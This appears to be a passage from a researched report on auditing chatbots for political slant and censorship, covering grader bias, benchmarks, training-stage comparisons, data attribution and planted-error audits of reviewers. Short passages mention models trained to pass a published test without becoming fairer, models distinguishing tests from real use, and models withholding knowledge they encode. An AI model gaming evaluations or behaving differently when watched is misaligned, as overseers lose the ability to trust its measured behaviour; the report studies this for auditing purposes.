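Most tests use a blank account, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may give different people different answers. To measure this, the Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the midterms. Each asked the same questions in their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Answers to the same question vary by chance, so the researchers compared the difference between memory-on and memory-off answers with the difference between two memory-off answers.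 Graders from Anthropic and OpenAI rated the slant of every answer on a seven-point scale and were not told whether memory had been on.

Personalisation increased the difference in slant by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the scale. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The results are preliminary and the effects are small. But an average across all users could miss the movement entirely, because shifts towards Democrats in some accounts cancel shifts towards Republicans in others. The earlier finding that models move right when a user appears to be a conservative Republican is consistent with these results.

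Web search can add a slant that tests of the model alone will miss. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports on an audit by NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sites. Of 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem, but anyone can check who runs a cited site. Search results are not part of training, so this slant would not count as training-induced censorship. OpenAI left web search out of its test, which makes the test better for studying the model but less informative about the product people use.

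### Slant as readers perceive it

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people rather than models to judge political slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had Americans compare the answers head to head without being told which models wrote them. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each.

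*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people perceived nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a larger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's models. On average, people's ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. xAI's models had the second-strongest perceived slant to the left, even though the company advertises unbiased answers. Grok, xAI's model, strongly preferred Republicans in the 2026 study, which suggests that results for one version of a model may apply poorly to a later one, though the two studies also used very different tests.

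The best feature of this evidence is that Republicans and Democrats both saw a slant to the left. If only Republicans had seen it, their judgment might have reflected their own politics. One answer, from an Alibaba model, argued for abolishing the death penalty because human life is always valuable. People of either party could notice that it mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence.

Instructing a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted, and people trusted them more. These answers used words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides" more often. That may reflect better coverage, but a model could also learn to sound balanced while giving less information. Hall acknowledges that people may see a correct answer as biased and an incorrect one as neutral, so ratings of perceived slant work better for questions about the death penalty than for questions about vaccines.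 Ratings also can't reveal that an answer omits something readers don't know about, and Hall considers the large surveys needed to collect them too expensive to run regularly.

### Graders that share the bias they measure

Developers use models to grade answers because people are too slow and expensive to judge thousands of them after every change. But a grader can be politically biased. Suppose it adds one point out of ten to any left-leaning essay. A model that writes left-leaning essays worth 6 and right-leaning ones worth 7 will appear balanced, and a balanced model will appear to favour the left.

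The direction of a grader's error is hard to guess. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models label the politics of news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. A grader with these faults would exaggerate slant to the left and overlook slant to the right, even if its own answers leaned left. Training a model to satisfy this grader could push the model to the right of neutral. Grading a chatbot's answer is a different task from labelling an article, so each grader needs its own test.

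Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against other models. It agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of judgements about even-handedness and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. The model graders were therefore more consistent than the human ones, which helps developers compare two versions of a model.

Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. The six models' even-handedness scores average about 90%. Two graders who each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so 92% agreement is only 10 points above chance. Graders trained on similar web text may also agree because they make the same mistakes. Some of the disagreement between people may come from real political differences over what is fair, which a developer would want to know about.

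Claude's and GPT-5's overall results were less similar than one might expect from their individual judgements. The scores they gave the tested models had a correlation of 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing views and 0.82 for refusals. With only six models in the main comparison, one outlier such as Llama 4 can greatly affect a correlation.

A developer can measure a grader's errors by testing it on essays with known flaws. It could start with pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning essays that people with different politics agree are equally good. It could then remove evidence from the left-leaning essay in half the pairs and from the right-leaning essay in the other half. A balanced grader would detect the missing evidence equally often on both sides and rarely object to the original pairs.

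### Rising scores on a public test

Anthropic's models have improved on the company's test since 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports 98.3% even-handedness for Mythos 5.1, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain came mainly on requests for funny political stories and requests to persuade the user. The tests used no system prompt, so they show the effect of training better than the 2025 tests, in which Claude models were instructed to be even-handed.

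Later models score about the same or higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October 2026, Anthropic reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). A score of 99% on 1,350 pairs means only about 14 failures, so the test can barely measure further improvement.

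The Stochastic Parrot, a largely automated website, ran its own test with 36 pairs and graders from outside Anthropic. One grader judged Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on all 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34, and the other judged both even-handed on 35. This broadly supports Anthropic's result, but 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate as low as 82%. Repeating a single pair can reveal more. Asked ten times for each side to write an email to a neighbour, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined 7 times for the Republican side and once for the Democratic side. One pair is weak evidence about a whole model, but it gives the developer something specific to investigate.

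A model can also score well because it was trained for the test. A developer that rewards a model for passing paired prompts may teach it to treat both sides alike in persuasive essays without making it fairer in other situations. OpenAI built its evaluation to train models as well as test them. Anthropic published its prompts and its grader's instructions, so others can repeat the test, but any developer can also train on it. A developer could reduce the problem by keeping some topics and kinds of task out of training, and outside testers could write new prompts for each release.

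Models may also recognise tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal activity seems largely to distinguish tests from real use, though Anthropic has so far found that this has only modest effects on behaviour. Still, a request for a persuasive essay on a standard controversy looks more like a test than a student's half-finished homework does, so developers should also check a sample of real political conversations.

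Companies that grade themselves choose the topics, the settings and what counts as a valid refusal. In Anthropic's 2025 comparison, Claude had a system prompt that asked for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. But it published a result in which Gemini and Grok scored slightly higher than Claude, which is some evidence that it did not design the test simply to win. When Anthropic later improved how its grader handled unusual output formats for Sonnet 5's system card, the scores of older models shifted slightly, so a fair comparison over time requires running old and new models on the same version of the test.

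### American politics, mostly in English

OpenAI first tested in American English and reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, though the amount and direction could differ. Anthropic's test focuses on current American politics and examines single answers to short prompts, so it can't detect a slant that develops during a long conversation.

A good score on American topics is little evidence that a model will criticise the Thai king. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of the Oversight Board's requests to criticise targets in restrictive countries. Its successor, Sonnet 4.5, refused 3% of the requests in Anthropic's test. The models and prompts differ, so the gap doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 also refuses to criticise targets in restrictive countries, but Anthropic's test could not have detected such refusals because it covered American topics.

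Translating the American prompts would help only a little. A Thai speaker may never ask about school vouchers or the American border, and the main disagreements in Thailand don't divide neatly into liberal and conservative. Local people would have to choose the topics, write both sides of each pair and decide what a full answer contains. In countries where criticising the ruler is a crime, some of them would have to do this from exile.

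## Auditing the data and the corrections

Testing a model's answers can show that it refuses to write flyers about the Thai king more often than flyers about other rulers. The developer then has to find out whether the refusals come from the corpus, the example answers, the ratings or a later correction, because each needs a different fix. An auditor with access to saved versions of the model and its training data can often narrow down the source.

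### Comparing saved versions of a model

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved partway through training. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 checkpoints from each major stage, along with the training datasets, so anyone can give each version the same requests. Suppose a model refuses 5% of requests for flyers about the king after training on example answers, and 40% after preference training. In that case, something in the preference stage raised the refusal rate, though perhaps only in combination with earlier training.

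*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports a jump of this kind in the Instruct version of Olmo 3.1. A bias towards harmless options stayed flat while the model trained on example answers, then rose sharply during preference training. The Think version of Olmo 3 went through the same stages without acquiring the bias. Its preference data compared a strong model's reasoning with a weak model's, while the Instruct data compared chat answers. The content of the comparisons therefore seems to have mattered more than the training method.

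*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests for political censorship in Qwen2.5, a Chinese model whose base and post-trained versions are both public. The researchers trained the base version to reproduce the post-trained version's internal activity on harmless prompts. The two versions then matched on every other subject tested except political subjects sensitive in China. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such gap. Post-training probably introduced the difference in Qwen, but the researchers acknowledge that the comparison can't show that anyone intended it.

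Later stages also build on earlier ones. Liu and colleagues compared five sequences of post-training because one sequence isn't enough to separate a stage's effects from those of earlier stages. A cleaner test is to give two versions of a model the same later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports this test on small models that differed only in the last part of pretraining. A slight difference in ability remained, which must have come from pretraining.

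If an audit finds that a training stage didn't change a model's values, the method used there may still change them with different data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four models through post-training, using 550 questions on disputed subjects. When a small Llama 3 model learned from WildChat conversations, the probability that it gave a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of that training. With another set of example answers, neutrality hardly changed and support for immigration rose by 15 points. Standard preference training then changed the models' values much less, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers built pairs that differed in values, preference training did change the models' values.

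Some leanings appear before post-training. Ceron and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model's stances correlated at about 0.9 with those in its pretraining data. After the next training stage, the model's stances correlated at 0.96 with those in the example answers used in that stage. They infer that pretraining largely set these stances. However, the datasets' stances were too similar to identify one as the source, and base models answer such questions inconsistently.

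In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints for social stereotypes. In one OLMo 2 model, most of the stereotyping appeared within the first 7% of pretraining. They also compared ten copies of a model that differed only in their random starting conditions. Overall scores varied by about 4 points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. If political leanings vary as much, a developer who removes one data source, retrains once and sees a 5-point shift can't tell whether the removal caused it. Comparing several training runs with and without the source would show whether it did.

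Retraining a model on changed data gives the best evidence that the data causes its behavior. Waight and colleagues did this by adding state news to Llama 2's training data, and *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* charts the effect at successive checkpoints.

### Tracing an answer to matching documents

Retraining is expensive, so an auditor first needs to know which documents to suspect. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of an OLMo model's training data for passages identical to parts of the model's answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the developers sorted the corpus in advance, roughly as a dictionary sorts words. The tool finds the longest matches, keeps the most distinctive, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how closely their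 vocabulary fits the whole conversation. If an answer about the Communist Party contains a slogan, the tool can list training documents that contain it.

Its developers warn that a matching page should not be taken as the cause of the model's output or as a source that supports it. The model might have written the same sentence without that page. When a model graded relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, the top-ranked documents averaged 1.82.

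Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026), in *InfiniSearch*, show that matching exact wording can mislead. They asked OLMo 2 about vicarious trauma, the distress of people who help trauma victims. OLMoTrace matched the phrase "such as anxiety, depression, burnout" to passages about doctors' mental disorders and about perfectionism. Their tool has a language model suggest related terms, such as "compassion fatigue", and searches for combinations of them. When they ranked both tools' results together, no OLMoTrace document placed higher than 46th. This was a single example, and their tool is much slower, taking about 33 seconds for its first step on a far smaller collection. Searching by meaning is still an advantage in political audits, because a government's account can spread in many wordings.

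Finding the source of a particular claim is still unreliable. For *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on an invented encyclopedia, so they knew which article supported each answer. Their best method placed the right article among its top ten results 52% of the time, compared with 37% for the best existing search method.

### Estimating a document's influence

A document's influence is how the model's answer would change if the model were trained without that document. Retraining a large model once for every document is infeasible, so researchers estimate the change from gradients. A document's gradient is the direction in which learning from it would push the model's parameters. If that push would also make the answer more likely, the document gets a high influence score. The usual formula for this score is *g*qᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*d, where *g*q and *g*d are the gradients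 for the answer and the document, and *H* describes how the training loss curves as the parameters change.

Text can influence a model's answer without stating the relevant fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) estimated how passages in a corpus of 160 billion tokens influenced a model with 8 billion parameters. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, but the passages their method found did more to raise the probability of the model's answer. Many of these only reinforced general patterns, such as which names are common. An auditor who looked only for articles praising a ruler could therefore miss other text that influenced the model's answers about that ruler.

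*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) checked four methods against 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, a small older model. A correlation of 1 would mean a method perfectly ranked the effects of removing data.

| Method | What it requires | Correlation with actual retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | A new training run that saves its intermediate states | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints | 0.39 |
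| EK-FAC | One checkpoint and the training data | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | One checkpoint and the training data, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

The accurate method is the hardest to apply to a finished commercial model because it has to follow the whole training run. The methods that need less compute still need a lot at full scale. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) covered models with up to 52 billion parameters, but the compute required kept the researchers from studying the larger assistant whose answers they wanted to explain. Chang and colleagues searched a corpus about 1/37 the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix.

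Repetition makes the estimates worse, which is a serious problem for tracing propaganda. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented facts and varied how many documents stated each one. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10%. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced its success to almost nothing.

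The usual training penalty is partly at fault. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct word. If a model gives the correct next word of a slogan a probability of 99%, the factor is 0.01, so the words it knows best barely affect the gradient. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. With these changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points for several methods. The tests used small sets of invented facts, so the gain for political text is unknown.

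The same slant can be worded in many ways, so tracing one wording is not enough. Quirke and colleagues' software can take several answers that a grader has scored for a behaviour and estimate which training examples encouraged the high-scoring ones. If the grader is biased, the software would identify the wrong documents. It is therefore safest to use any influence score only to choose candidate documents, then remove them, retrain a small model and see whether the slant shrinks.

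### Knowledge a model lacks or withholds

If a model never mentions a police shooting, the remedy depends on whether it learned about the shooting. Researchers check by repeating the question, asking it in other languages, or examining the model's written reasoning or internal activity. Casademunt and colleagues could tell that censored Chinese models had learned some facts because the models occasionally stated them. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tests DeepSeek on 646 sensitive topics. Only 12 produced an error or an empty reply, but the model's reasoning sometimes contained material that its final answer left out.

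A model can fail to state a fact it knows for reasons other than censorship. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. They compared scores based on the model's word probabilities with those from a small program that read its internal activity. Measured knowledge was 40% higher on average with the internal scores, with gains ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. For 9% of questions, the internal score ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

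Those questions were about facts such as authors, spouses and record labels, which no developer had reason to suppress. A gap between what a model encodes about a massacre and what it outputs therefore suggests withholding only if it is larger than the gap for equally obscure facts about floods or football.

A test that finds no hidden knowledge doesn't prove that the model lacks it, since the test may be too weak. If the corpus is open, the auditor can also search it for accounts of the shooting. If neither the model nor the corpus shows any trace of the event, the model probably doesn't know about it because the training data didn't cover it.

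### Planting errors to test the reviewers

To check whether error correction is balanced, an auditor has to know which statements are wrong before human or model reviewers see them. Real training data don't come with the errors marked, so the auditor can plant some.

The auditor starts with statements that favour each of two parties and that people with different politics have checked for accuracy. The auditor leaves some unchanged and makes comparable changes to the others, such as turning a fall in unemployment from 6% to 4% into a fall from 6% to 3%. All of these statements are mixed into the reviewers' ordinary work, and the reviewers don't know which ones are planted. The auditor then compares how often reviewers caught the errors in statements favouring each party, and how often they wrongly corrected the accurate ones. The planted errors are removed before training.

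If the auditor hands the statements directly to reviewers, the test covers their judgement but not their search for errors. If the auditor plants the statements earlier, among the material from which reviewers choose what to check, the test also covers whether they search both sides equally hard for errors.

A small audit can easily miss a large imbalance. The number of statements needed per side to compare rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ is roughly (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the true rates are equal. The 0.84 sets the audit's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of that size, at 80%.

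| Difference the audit should detect | Statements per side |
|---|---|
| Catch rates of 80% and 70% | About 290 planted errors |
| Catch rates of 80% and 75% | About 1,090 planted errors |
| False correction rates of 2% and 4% | About 1,140 accurate statements |

Suppose reviewers catch 232 of 290 errors favouring party A and 203 of 290 favouring party B. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17. With only 50 errors per side, the same rates would give an interval from about −7 to 27, which is compatible with no difference. Both intervals are valid only if the verdicts are independent. If a few reviewers make all the judgements, the result reflects those reviewers more than the procedure, and the audit needs more reviewers as well as more errors.

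Planted errors test only the kinds of mistake the auditor thought of. Altered figures are easy to make and score, but misleading omissions are probably more common in political writing. An auditor can plant those too, by deleting a relevant fact from each side's accounts, though people will disagree more about which deletions count as errors.

### Blind review

Physicists deal with a similar temptation by hiding results from themselves. In *Blind analysis: Hide results to seek the truth* (2015), the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommend the practice to other sciences. A computer might add a secret number to every measurement or scramble the labels on the data. The team looks for faults and settles its methods before revealing the true result. If the physicists who followed Millikan had worked this way, they could not have checked a reading more carefully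 just because it was far from his.

In 2010, a few physicists working on the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors also secretly inserted an artificial signal into their teams' data. Their colleagues found it, analysed it for months and drafted a paper before learning that it was a test.

A 1977 psychology experiment is a close human parallel to the political audit. Michael Mahoney sent journal reviewers versions of a paper with the same methods but different results. The manuscript accidentally contained a small technical mistake. About 70% of the reviewers whose version contradicted their presumed theoretical views noticed it, compared with about 25% of those whose version supported them. The groups were small, but an audit with planted political errors would measure the same kind of difference in how often mistakes are caught.

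Some work on language models already uses parts of this practice. Companies that sell human labelling often mix in questions with known answers to catch careless raters. The assistants who compared GPT-3.5's answers for Waight and colleagues did not know which language had produced each one. Neither precaution compares how well raters catch errors on each political side. Nobody seems to have published an audit that uses planted errors to make this comparison for the people or models that correct training data.

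The wording of a statement usually reveals which side it favors, so that is harder to hide than a number. An auditor can replace the parties' names with neutral labels, but this also removes the cue that might bias the reviewer. It therefore helps to give some reviewers the real names and others the neutral labels. If reviewers who see real names catch 80% of the planted errors on one side and 70% on the other, but those who see neutral labels catch about 77% on both, the names probably caused the difference. If the gap remains with neutral labels, the planted errors on one side may have been easier to spot.

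Neutral labels can also make routine corrections fairer. One person could look up the source of a claim, and another could check the claim against it with the names masked. This works for figures and quotations, but not for a statement such as "vaccines cause autism", whose politics are obvious without names. Model graders make the comparison easier, because a developer can swap the parties' names and rerun the test. The grader may still identify the parties if the event is famous, so the test should also include invented parties.

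The analyst should also work blind, with the parties labelled "side 1" and "side 2" until the scoring rules are final. This prevents the analyst from counting doubtful corrections only when they support a preferred conclusion.

### What outsiders can see

The checks available to an outsider depend on what the developer publishes.

| Access | What outsiders can check | What usually remains unknown |
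|---|---|---|
| Training data, checkpoints and parameters | What the corpus contains, when a skew appears, and how retraining on other data changes it | What the developer intended and how it instructed its raters |
| Parameters alone | Behaviour without the company's filters, signs of withheld knowledge, and the effects of further training | What the corpus left out and which errors reviewers corrected |
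| A chat window | Refusals, slant, and differences between languages or paired prompts | Whether training, a system prompt or a filter caused them |

A developer that publishes its base model as well as the final one moves part of the way up this table, as the Qwen comparison shows. Full openness doesn't by itself allow a planted-error audit, because outsiders can inspect the corrected data but can't add new statements to work the reviewers have already finished. To run one, outsiders need the developer's cooperation, or at least the model graders and instructions it used.

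The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. In the European Commission's template, companies list the main public datasets they used, and larger companies also list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content.

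This list could show that a company had collected a state news agency's website, but it would show much less about reprinted text, because a machinery manufacturer's domain name doesn't show that its pages repeat official wording. The summary also doesn't have to include the share of each side's text that filters removed, or the reviewers' catch rates.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to provide a high-level description of their datasets, including whether and why they cleaned or modified the data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to disclose trade secrets.

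That concern has some merit. Companies spend heavily on finding good mixtures of data, and a rival could copy an exact mixture for free if it were published. Publishing a corpus can also expose personal information, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues acknowledge that their search tool makes private, copyrighted and abusive text easier to find. A government that knew which websites counted most in training would know where to place its propaganda. Fear of copyright claims is a weaker reason for secrecy from the public's point of view, since some of the claims may be justified. However, Ruckdeschel and colleagues warn that lawsuits aimed mainly at commercial companies could perversely fall on open research projects, which disclose much more.

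These are good reasons to keep some documents and exact proportions private, but not to withhold the results of an audit. An independent auditor could examine the data under a confidentiality agreement and choose the planted errors, so the company couldn't pick easy ones. The company could then publish the catch rate and false correction rate for each side, and the number of statements each rate is based on, without disclosing its corpus or recipe.
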